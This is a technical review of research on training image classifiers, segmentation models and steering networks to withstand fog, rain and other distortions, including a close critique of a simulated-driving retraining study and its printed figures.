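The first term is a faint negative of the picture, so it lines up exactly with every object and reduces the contrast between them. The second term is the cloudy pattern, which random coarse noise roughly resembles. Fog noise has nothing like the first term, because its random numbers are unrelated to the picture. A frequency profile gives the strength of each wave but not the position of its stripes, so two quite different changes can share a profile, just as a page of text has the same letter counts as a random jumble of its letters.

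Yin and colleagues offer another reason. Most of a photograph's content is in its coarse structure, so a network can learn to do without fine detail much more easily than without coarse structure.

Changing the contrast of training pictures imitates the first term, which adding fog noise does not. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, fine-tuned a classifier with contrast changes on 100 ImageNet classes. Its results improved on synthetic fog, frost and brightness, and its error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8%. Training on coarse changes can therefore help in synthetic fog if the changes have the right structure.

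### How closely the training images resemble the test

Another explanation is that training on a distortion helps with whatever affects the network in a similar way. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this with nine simple operations from AugMix, a widely used augmentation method from 2019. AugMix puts a picture $x$ through several short chains of random operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results with the original:

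$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,x + m\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\,A_k(x)$$

Each $A_k$ is a chain of one to three operations, the $w_k$ are random weights that add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. AugMix also adds a loss term that is lower when the network's predictions for the original and altered versions of an image are similar.

Although none of the nine operations is a blur, overlaying several slightly shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur. Networks trained with geometric operations did much better on motion blur than the baseline, while those trained with colour operations did no better. Training images can therefore resemble a test distortion even when that distortion was left out of the training set.

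To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network with ordinary training and recorded how an operation $t$ changes the activations $\hat f$ in its last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of pictures. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the gap between the corruption and the closest augmentation in a large random sample:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big], \qquad d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

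Here $a$ runs over 100,000 sampled augmentations, and $\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]$ is the average effect of the corruption. The measure uses the closest augmentation instead of the average over all of them because a few good examples seem to be enough. In networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise.

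The nine operations can form 512 sets, and Mintun and colleagues trained networks on all of them. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance between the operations and the corruption went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, and fog was a partial exception because AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error on fog.

They also built a new test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike the usual 15. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both tests. On ImageNet pictures, that rate was about 58%. The table shows how many percentage points each method took off it.

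| Training method | Gain on the usual 15 | Gain on the ten dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainting in random artistic styles | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment makes its pictures by running photographs through an image-processing network with deliberately altered weights. DeepAugment and AugMix, which both produce varied pictures, kept more than half of their gains on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian, which only adds noise, lost nearly all of its gain. The new corruptions are not simply harder, because several strong networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation did about equally well on both tests.

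Mintun and colleagues suggest glare as an example of an important distortion that could defeat a driving system with good benchmark scores.

Their results also help explain the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found. Adding unrelated distortions to the training set usually did little harm as long as the set also contained a distortion similar to the one tested. A network trained only on clean and noisy images has no examples similar to fog to learn from.

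### Texture and shape

The case for repainting photographs in random artistic styles starts from evidence that networks rely more on texture than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they went by shape 96% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so 22% of the time.

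The researchers then repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Repainting replaces an object's surface with arbitrary brushwork but mostly preserves its outline, so texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. It also did better than the ordinary network on almost every distortion, with blur the exception. This seems promising for bad weather, because fog and rain can hide surface detail while leaving a car's outline visible.

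But repainting also makes the training pictures much more varied, which could be why it helps. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training classifiers on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from photographs. They used 20 ImageNet classes and included ordinary photographs in every network's training data.

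| Added training pictures | Answers based on shape, out of 100 | Accuracy on the 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made the network rely more on shape than training on repainted photographs did, but it slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. The most accurate network relied relatively little on shape. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the variety of styles and that the greater reliance on shape is a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked almost as well as those from paintings.

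Some researchers also doubt that networks depend on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflicting-cue pictures have the misleading texture all over the background as well as on the object. They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes such as the curve of a wheel. People kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture in place, so the 80% may overstate how well the network does without texture. Even so, the large drop after shuffling is hard to explain if the network mainly uses texture.

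Mummadi and colleagues also looked at how much of a network has to change. They retrained only the scale and offset settings of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, on one corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur and from 67% to 81% on frost. They tested each network on the corruption it had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the gains carry over to other corruptions. It does suggest that an ordinary network already has many useful features and that retraining can work by giving them more weight. That may be why brief fine-tuning can have a large effect.

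### Combining many augmentations

Training on a single distortion can harm performance on others, so most recent methods combine several. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists successors to AugMix that mix artistic styles, spatial changes and frequencies, along with others that combine separately trained networks.

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added random wave patterns to AugMix. The error on corrupted images fell from 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, the only notable losses at the highest severity were on contrast and impulse noise. Noise made from wave patterns did serious harm in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but it did little harm here, where it was one of many augmentations. Soklaski and colleagues also tried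 adding four operations that overlap with the test corruptions. This left the CIFAR-10 error at 10.9% and lowered the CIFAR-100 error only to 35.5%, a smaller benefit than the similarity explanation would suggest.

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined pictures from a generative model with artistic repainting and TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen image operation. On corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, TrivialAugment alone raised accuracy by 17 points and repainting alone by 13, but their gains overlapped, and together they raised it by 21. Adding Mixup and CutMix, which combine different pictures and their labels, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

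The full combination also gained less on dissimilar corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues would predict. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 23 points on the usual 15 corruptions and by 15 points on the dissimilar ones. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide, it rose by 25 and 14 points.

Siedel and colleagues also found that Fréchet inception distance, the measure of resemblance that Assion and colleagues used for artificial rain, poorly predicted how useful generated pictures were for training. Repainting about half of the generated pictures gave the best results with CIFAR-100, even though it made the set much less like the original photographs by that measure.

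*AGVBench* (2026) compared augmentation methods for recognizing people by their veins and found a related pattern. Combining different types of method consistently improved accuracy, while combining methods of the same type added little. This task is far from driving, though, and some of the gains came from softening the training labels rather than altering images.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a mathematical account of why augmentation can help with distortions that were not in the training set. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. Yoo and Yoon prove, under certain assumptions, that augmentations which cover the immediate surroundings of each training picture lead to flatter minima. They then derive a limit on the loss under new conditions, which in simplified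 form is

$$R_{\text{weather}} < R_{\text{augmented}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Div}(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{weather}}) + \text{complexity}.$$

$R_{\text{augmented}}$ is the loss on the augmented training pictures, and Div measures how much the original training pictures differ from those in the new conditions. Wider coverage around each picture reduces the complexity term but doesn't change Div. If clear and bad-weather pictures hardly overlap, half of Div is close to 1, which makes the limit too loose to be useful for a loss that runs from 0 to 1. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect augmentation to help with mild changes than with a snowstorm.

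### Tests on driving images

Researchers have tested few of these explanations directly on street scenes. Mintun and colleagues applied their similarity measure only to CIFAR and ImageNet images. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on repainted street photographs, and it performed better on corrupted ones, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from shape and how much from variety.

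Saikia and colleagues came closest to testing the frequency explanation on real roads. They averaged the predictions of two networks, one fine-tuned on noise and blur and the other on contrast changes. Training also penalized the first network for rapid fluctuations in its first layer's output. Both networks had already been trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. The researchers then fine-tuned the pair on clear-weather objects from BDD100K and tested it on DAWN, a set of 1,000 road pictures taken in severe weather. In one test the networks classified objects cropped from the pictures, and in the other they served as the core of a Faster R-CNN detector.

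| Test and training | Fog | Rain | Sandstorm | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error, ordinary training | 26.3% | 16.1% | 30.3% | 21.5% |
| Classification error, AugMix and DeepAugment pair | 19.0% | 10.8% | 21.4% | 13.5% |
| Classification error, frequency pair | 17.7% | 10.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| Detection AP, ordinary training | 21.5 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| Detection AP, AugMix and DeepAugment pair | 25.4 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 24.2 |
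| Detection AP, frequency pair | 24.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 33.4 |

Varied augmentation brought most of the improvement in classification, and the frequency pair added a little more. In detection, the frequency pair did slightly worse than the other pair in fog and rain. Its overall advantage comes almost entirely from snow, where it scored higher than in clear weather (32.6). That is strange, and the paper's average AP figures do not match its scores for the four conditions, so the detection results should be read with caution.

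The frequency pair also trained on extra distortions that the other pair did not, so the comparison does not isolate the value of specializing by frequency. Saikia and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 100 ImageNet classes. Two networks that both trained on all the extra distortions averaged 29.0% error on corrupted pictures. Splitting the distortions between them lowered the error only to 28.4%, and adding the penalty on the first layer lowered it to 25.9%.

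On DAWN, they also tried using unlabelled bad-weather pictures to recalculate the averages and spreads in the normalisation layers, without retraining any weights. This lowered the ordinary network's classification error from 23.5% to 16.8%, almost matching the 16.4% of a single network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. Applying the same adjustment to that network lowered its error to 13.6%. Unlike the augmentation, however, the adjustment required pictures of the bad weather itself.

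## A retraining experiment tested in simulated fog, rain and sunset

Most of the experiments behind these explanations used classifiers and small photographs. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether retraining on ordinary image distortions helps driving models cope with weather. They retrained a segmentation model and a steering model, then tested both in fog, rain and other conditions produced by a game engine. Both models improved in every condition. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the distortions, because the retraining also gave each model new scenes or roads to learn from.

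### Choosing the distortions

Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 kinds of distortion from the research literature. They dropped six: rotation, shearing, reflection, two methods that use neural networks to repaint the image, and zoom blur. Zoom blur took 96 milliseconds per image, too slow for a simulator that produces 30 images a second. The other 32 include noise, blur, colour changes, black patches and small shifts of the image. Five are meant to imitate weather or lighting (frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness and contrast), but none imitates rain.

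The researchers increased each distortion until they could no longer understand the scene. They set the maximum strength just below that point and divided the range into five equal steps.

Before retraining, the two models had different weaknesses. The segmentation model, SegFormer, scored an mIoU of 0.66 on clear images. Impulse noise lowered this to 0.41 on average and to 0.21 at full strength, while brightness and contrast changes had no measurable effect. The steering model, DAVE-2, completed 96% of its test roads in the Udacity simulator under impulse noise, but only 24% when a filter swapped or inverted the colours and 20% when the image shifted. Retraining on a broad mixture of distortions therefore made sense, because no short list would have covered the weaknesses of both models.

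### Segmentation on a simulated highway

The segmentation experiment used Virtual KITTI's computer-generated copies of real drives. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, describe how they built the scenes and the weather. They generated fog with a volumetric formula. They simulated rain as falling particles but did not model how drops on the camera bend light. For sunset, they changed the lighting to match the time shortly before night.

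Lambertenghi and colleagues started with a small SegFormer already trained on real Cityscapes photographs. They trained it for ten epochs on three city scenes from Virtual KITTI, all in clear weather. They then retrained it for one more epoch on a fourth scene, a long forest road in clear weather, with the distortions applied at maximum strength. The test scene was a highway. Each weather version of the highway has the same cars and camera path, so, unlike with real recordings such as ACDC, differences between the scores reflect the weather.

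The model also improved in clear weather, so part of each weather gain may have nothing to do with weather. A simple correction is to subtract the clear-weather gain:

$$\text{surplus}_w = (\text{after}_w - \text{before}_w) - (\text{after}_{\text{clear}} - \text{before}_{\text{clear}})$$

| Simulated condition | mIoU before | mIoU after | Gain | Surplus over the clear-weather gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
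| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.055 | – |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 0.155 | 0.100 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 0.265 | 0.210 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.042 | −0.013 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 | 0.038 | −0.017 |

Performance improved much more in fog and rain than in clear weather. It improved barely more at sunset, and slightly less in morning and overcast conditions. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

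The subtraction assumes that a general improvement would add the same amount to every score, which may be wrong. Another reasonable assumption is that it would close the same share of the gap between each score and a perfect one. In clear weather, retraining closed 16% of that gap. If the same share applies elsewhere, the surplus is 0.05 for fog, 0.165 for rain and 0.01 for sunset. The fog result therefore depends a good deal on which assumption is used, but the rain result holds under both.

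Retraining had no weather-related loss to repair at sunset, because the model already scored slightly higher there than in clear weather. This is consistent with how little brightness and contrast filters affected it. It is also roughly consistent with results from an updated version of the same virtual scenes. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) reports that only fog and rain significantly worsened depth estimates from pairs of images. In the original version, however, sunset lowered the accuracy of two car-tracking programs that Gaidon and colleagues tested by 6 to 7 points, compared with 8 to 12 points for rain and 45 to 57 for fog.

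The simulated sunset is also a poor stand-in for driving into low sun because, judging by its score of 0.685, glare probably hid very little of the scene.

Retraining closed about three quarters of the performance gap between rain and clear weather, even though the training images included no rain filter. A likely reason is that raindrops look somewhat like the specks in the noise and snow filters. That would fit Mintun and colleagues' finding that training on some distortions helps with others that affect a network in a similar way. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

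In fog, retraining closed only about a third of the gap, even though the training distortions included a fog filter. Unlike the simulated fog, the filter's fog does not thicken with distance, which may have limited the gain.

### Lane keeping with an expert in the background

The second experiment was a closed-loop test in which DAVE-2 had to keep a car in its lane and control its speed in the Udacity simulator.

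Retraining a steering model on distorted images requires a correct command for every image. Lambertenghi and colleagues obtained these commands from a conventional controller with two parts. One part calculated the steering angle needed to follow a line of points along the road. The other set the throttle from the target speed and slowed the car if it strayed far from the lane centre. The controller used the car's position instead of the camera image, so the distortions could not affect its commands.

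The controller first drove the training roads in clear conditions, and DAVE-2 learned from recordings of these drives. The researchers then generated two new roads and had DAVE-2 drive on them while distorting its camera images at all five strengths. The controller ran in the background without moving the car, and the software recorded what it would have done. DAVE-2 then trained on these new recordings for one epoch.

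The test roads were different again. The researchers used the simulator's fog, rain and snow and added four lighting conditions, which they list from lightest to darkest as dawn, moonshine, starry and dark/overcast. They did not test sunset. The table gives the results as printed. Jitter measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes, relative to lane width, and covers completed runs only.

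| Simulated condition | Success before | Success after | Failures before | Failures after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 5 | 3 | 2.32% | 5.20% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 12 | 6 | 4.18% | 3.93% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 8 | 3 | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 9 | 3 | 3.08% | 4.39% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 6 | 5 | 2.56% | 4.47% |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 | 2.68% | 3.98% |
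| Starry | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 | 2.78% | 3.29% |
| Dark/overcast | 5% (probably 50%) | 85% | 7 | 2 | 2.66% | 3.33% |

Nearly all the failures were cars leaving their lane. Two were runs that exceeded the time limit, one in moonshine and one in the starry condition, and neither recurred after retraining. The retrained car also drove faster in moonshine, where its average time for a completed run fell from 98 seconds to 25. In clear conditions it was slower, taking 35 seconds instead of 28.

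### Checking the printed numbers

The printed success rates don't fit the stated number of test roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that they used 15 roads, chosen so that the original model would complete ten of them in clear conditions. That would be 67%, but the printed rate is 64%, which is 9 out of 14. With 14 roads, 15 of the 16 printed success rates match the failure counts. For example, twelve failures leave two successes, or 14%, and three failures leave eleven, or 78% if the decimals are dropped.

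The exception is the 5% for dark/overcast before retraining, because no whole number of completed roads out of 14 or 15 gives 5%. The figure is probably missing a zero, since seven failures out of 14 would be 50%.

The paper's discussion relies on this slip when it describes dark/overcast as the most challenging condition and reports an increase of up to 80% there. With the likely correction, the gain is about 36 percentage points, and fog was the hardest condition for the original model.

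Out of 14 roads, the retrained model completed two more than the original model in clear conditions. It completed eight more in moonshine and the starry condition, six more in fog and snow, five more in rain and dark/overcast, and only one more at dawn.

A difference of one or two roads out of 14 could easily be luck. If retraining had no effect and the runs were independent, a difference as large as the one in clear conditions would occur about two times in three, according to an exact test. One as large as the change in moonshine, from three roads to eleven, would occur less than one time in a hundred. The runs were not independent, because both models drove the same roads, but the large gains are clearly more than chance.

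The segmentation results have a similar problem. The paper's text gives the clear-weather mIoU after retraining as 0.78, an improvement of 18%, but the table gives 0.718, an improvement of 8%. The table is more likely to be right, since 0.718 is close to the scores for morning and overcast, and 0.78 looks like the same number with a digit missing. If 0.78 were correct, the clear-weather gain would be 0.117, the surplus would fall to 0.148 for rain and 0.038 for fog, and sunset would have gained less than clear weather.

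No corrected version seems to exist. A second copy of the paper has the same numbers. Neither the record at the Technical University of Munich nor the publication page at fortiss, the research institute where Lambertenghi and Stocco work, mentions a correction. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) present an expanded version of the software in *PerturbationDrive* but do not repeat the retraining.

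The increase in jitter deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it slight in most conditions, but jitter more than doubled in clear weather. Part of the increase could arise because the retrained model completed more roads, and the additional ones were probably difficult. The extra roads are unlikely to explain all of it. If jitter had stayed the same on the nine roads that the original model completed, and the retrained model had completed those nine and two more, the two extra roads would need an average jitter of about 18% to produce the reported figure. Weaving within the lane is a real drawback of the method, and Lambertenghi and colleagues do recommend that future work balance robustness against smooth driving.

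### Three other explanations for the gains

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that retraining on even unrealistic distortions makes driving models more resilient to natural changes in the environment. They take the clear-weather gains as a sign that retraining improved the models' overall robustness instead of fitting them too closely to the new conditions. This is possible, but their experiments cannot distinguish it from three other explanations.

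One possible explanation is that the models benefited from new scenery rather than from the distortions. SegFormer had trained on city streets but was tested on a highway. The forest road used for retraining is also a long open road, so it may have helped the model recognize verges, trees and distant traffic that the city scenes rarely contained. DAVE-2 was also retrained on two new roads. Neither experiment retrained a copy of the model on the same new images without distortions. The clear-weather gains are consistent with this explanation, but subtracting them from the gains in other conditions only roughly corrects for the missing comparison, because new scenery might help more in fog than in sunshine.

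The retraining data for DAVE-2 also showed different positions on the road. The original recordings came from a controller that drove well, so they would rarely show the view from near the edge of the lane. During the distorted drives, DAVE-2 steered and made mistakes, while the controller supplied the command that would bring the car back. The new recordings therefore trained DAVE-2 to recover from errors, which is useful in any weather. This could account for much of the improvement in lane keeping, and possibly for some of the jitter, if the model learned to correct its position more sharply.

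The third explanation is that some of the test weather may not have been truly unfamiliar. The training distortions included fog, snow and brightness filters, and the tests included simulated fog and snow and several changes of lighting. A gain in simulated fog after training on a fog filter is useful, but it is weaker evidence of general resilience than a gain in rain, for which there was no filter. The gains in dark conditions might also be evidence of general resilience if this library's brightness filter only adds light, as the standard one does, because then no filter directly imitated night.

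The distortions probably caused most of SegFormer's improvement in simulated rain, since there is no obvious reason that training on a clear forest road would help in rain. They probably also contributed to its improvement in fog. Its improvement at sunset looks like the general benefit of more training. DAVE-2 improved a lot in bad conditions, but it is hard to tell how much of that came from the distortions and how much from the recovery lessons.

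### From the simulator to the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues refer in their conclusion to greater robustness to "real-world environmental changes", but in discussing the study's limits they acknowledge that the gains may not carry over directly to real roads, where scenes are more complex and sensors are subject to noise and wear that a simulator cannot fully reproduce.

There is some evidence that Virtual KITTI is a reasonable substitute for real video in clear weather. Gaidon and colleagues took two tracking programs trained on real images and ran them on the five original recordings and their virtual copies. After they tuned the settings to make the results match as closely as possible, average accuracy differed by no more than half a point. But the real recordings were mostly sunny, so there was no real fog or rain to compare with the virtual versions.

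Training in the virtual scenes transfers less well. On seven other real videos, one of the trackers scored 78.1% after training on the five real recordings and 63.7% after training only on their virtual copies. The updated graphics in Virtual KITTI 2 narrowed the gap in a similar experiment by Cabon and colleagues, where the scores were 83.9% with real training videos and 71.5% with virtual ones. These losses occurred without any change in the weather, so a model that has learned to handle virtual rain would face the general difference between virtual and real scenes as well as the difference between virtual and real rain.

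### The experiment that would separate the explanations

For segmentation, the missing comparison would be cheap to run. It needs five copies of the same SegFormer, all trained first on the clear city scenes:

| Copy | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | starting point |
| B | forest road, undistorted | B minus A gives the effect of new scenery and extra training |
| C | forest road, all distortions | C minus B gives the effect of the distortions |
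| D | forest road, all distortions except the five weather and lighting filters | C minus D gives the effect of the filters that resemble the test |
| E | the original city scenes, all distortions | E minus A gives the effect of distorted training without a new scene |

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested only A and C. Copies B to E would need the same number of training steps, rather than one epoch each. If the researchers made a separate version of every forest image for each distortion, one epoch included each view about 30 times, while an epoch of undistorted images would include it once. Each copy would also need several training runs with different random seeds, to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

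Copy B matters most because its scores would show how much the distortions contributed to the published gains. If it scored about 0.52 in fog and 0.65 in rain, the distortions would account for none of the gains. If it reached only about 0.42 and 0.44, the original scores plus the clear-weather gain, the distortions would account for all of the improvement beyond those scores.

The steering model, DAVE-2, needs a different control, in which two copies train on the same distorted drives, one using the camera images saved before distortion and the other using the distorted images. The roads, car positions and expert commands would be the same for both copies, so any difference between them in simulated weather would come from the distortions. Letting DAVE-2 drive the two new roads with undistorted images would not be enough, because it would make fewer mistakes and the recordings would contain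 fewer recoveries. PerturbationDrive already logs both versions of the images during closed-loop tests, so if the researchers kept those logs, they could run this comparison without recording new training drives.

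## Steering and planning models, where errors build up during the drive

Unlike a segmentation model, which labels each image separately, a steering model affects the next image it sees. If it makes a mistake, the car moves off course and the next image shows the road from the wrong place. Recorded images can't reproduce this, because they show the road from the original driver's position no matter how the model would have steered.

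### How a small error grows

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and points 1 degree away from the direction of its lane. It drifts sideways at

$$15 \times \sin(1^\circ) \approx 0.26 \text{ metres per second}.$$

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car pointed 1 degree away from the lane's direction drifts sideways about 0.26 m per second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after a little over three seconds. A constant steering error is worse because it keeps turning the car. If the front wheels stay 1 degree off and the axles are 2.7 m apart, the car is about 0.7 m off course after one second and 2.9 m after two.

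A good network corrects the drift, provided that its training included views from off-centre positions. Drift also builds up faster when the errors are always in the same direction. If the 1-degree heading error switched sides at random in each of 30 images per second, the typical drift after one second would be about 5 cm instead of 26 cm. Glare that always pulls the steering to the left is therefore more dangerous than noise that makes it tremble, even if the errors are the same size on average.

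Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They tested three public steering networks on 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather. In the offline test, each network predicted steering angles for stored images of a scenario, and passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, it then drove the scenario itself, and passed if it stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

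| Network | Passed both tests | Passed on stored images, failed when driving | Failed on stored images, passed when driving | Failed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests gave conflicting results in 46% to 63% of the scenarios, almost always because a network that did well on stored images then drove badly. In one case the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

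The exact percentages depend on the pass marks, and the 2.5-degree limit is lenient. The researchers justify it by noting that a heading error of that size moves a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. But front wheels that are 2.5 degrees off for the same time would move it about 4 m. Each network also failed at least 72 of the 90 scenarios when driving in this simulator. Even so, in 150 of the 194 cases where a network passed on stored images, it failed when driving, so a pass on stored images was weak evidence that the network could drive the scenario.

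### Retraining judged on recorded frames

Much of the research on retraining steering networks has nevertheless used recorded frames. An early example, *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), applied nine kinds of image change, including fog and rain filters, to driving video. After a network was retrained on some of the altered images, its prediction error on others fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in artificial fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in artificial rain. Its error on the unaltered images fell from 0.10 to 0.09.

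This was an easy test because the training and test images came from the same recording, in which neighbouring frames look nearly identical. The filters were also crude. *DeepRoad* (2018) calls them unrealistic, noting that the rain was just a group of lines drawn over the picture.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, developed a more systematic method. It uses nine basic perturbations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and intensity. The researchers hoped that complicated effects such as snow would act on a network like mixtures of these simple ones. The method has four steps:

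1. **Measure sensitivity.** Train a network on ordinary images, then test it on each perturbation at several strengths. The accuracy score, MA, is the share of predictions within a given distance of the correct angle, averaged over six distances. Sensitivity is the change in MA per unit of Fréchet inception distance, which puts blur and colour changes on a common scale.
2. **Choose levels.** Space the strengths closely where accuracy changes quickly and widely where it changes slowly.
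3. **Retrain on the worst ones.** For each perturbation, find the level at which the current network is least accurate. Add those nine sets of images to the clean ones and train on everything.
4. **Repeat.** The worst levels can change as the network improves. After the last round, train on clean images alone, and stop if overall accuracy starts to fall.

In symbols, the method looks for

$$\max_\theta \; \min_p \; \text{MA}(\theta, U_p),$$

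where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $p$ for the chosen levels and $U_p$ for the clean images plus the nine altered sets. The first step showed that steering was least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to intensity, which changes a great deal at dusk or in low sun.

Shen and colleagues then tested the retrained network on seven corruptions they had left out of training: motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog. For one of their datasets, the table gives the average improvement in MA over ordinary training, in per cent.

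| Training method | Clean images | One basic perturbation | Several at once | Seven held-out corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels added at once | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Worst levels, ordinary network | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Worst levels, network with a frequency branch | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

Most of the advantage on the held-out corruptions comes from the frequency branch, an extra part of the network that analyzes the image as wave patterns. Without it, searching for the worst levels did only slightly better than adding all the levels at once.

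The paper's headline improvement of up to 77% in unfamiliar conditions is the largest single gain on the most favourable dataset. Average gains over the held-out corruptions ranged from 7% to 33% across four driving datasets. AugMix's averages were 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points lower.

None of the reported scores isolates real weather. The fog and snow come from the standard ImageNet-C filters, which ignore how far objects are from the camera. One of the four collections, from the self-driving company Waymo, contains varied real weather, but Shen and colleagues give no separate score for it. They tested only on recorded frames, so it is unknown how much the gains would help a moving car.

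### Changing the viewpoint instead of the weather

A fog filter changes the appearance of a picture but not the correct steering command. If the camera turns or shifts, the correct command changes too. A training pair $(x, y)$ then becomes $(T(x), S(y))$ instead of $(T(x), y)$, where $T$ alters the picture $x$ and $S$ corrects the command $y$. For example, if the altered picture makes the car appear to point too far left, the new command must steer it back to the right.

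*DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used viewpoint changes to train an end-to-end planner, a network that goes directly from camera images to a path for the car. Only 8% of the recorded paths in the dataset turned by more than 30 degrees, so the planner had few sharp bends to learn from. To simulate the car turning by up to 30 degrees, the researchers joined the views of neighbouring cameras and cropped a shifted window. They rotated the recorded path by the same angle in the opposite direction.

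Leaving out the rotated images lowered the planner's score from 87.1 to 86.4 out of 100. The benchmark, NAVSIM, simulates the chosen path without giving the planner new images along the way. Yao and colleagues cite research on noise and fog as their inspiration and call the technique corruption-based, but the result is about turning and isn't evidence about weather.

Viewpoint changes could still help in bad weather by teaching a network to recover after it drifts, as the recovery lessons in the 2025 lane-keeping experiment may have done.

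### Newer models in simulated weather

Leonhard and colleagues extended the distortion software from that experiment with effects that move smoothly from one frame to the next. Some are video overlays of rain, snow, smoke or glare, and others imitate drops that stick to the lens and slide down it. These effects can push the steering in the same direction for several seconds, which noise redrawn for every frame is unlikely to do.

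Their PerturbationDrive software also searches for combinations of road shape and distortion that make a car fail. To guide the search, the researchers ranked the distortions by their effect on DAVE-2 in 2,450 simulated scenarios (49 distortions at five strengths on ten roads). They report no tests in real weather.

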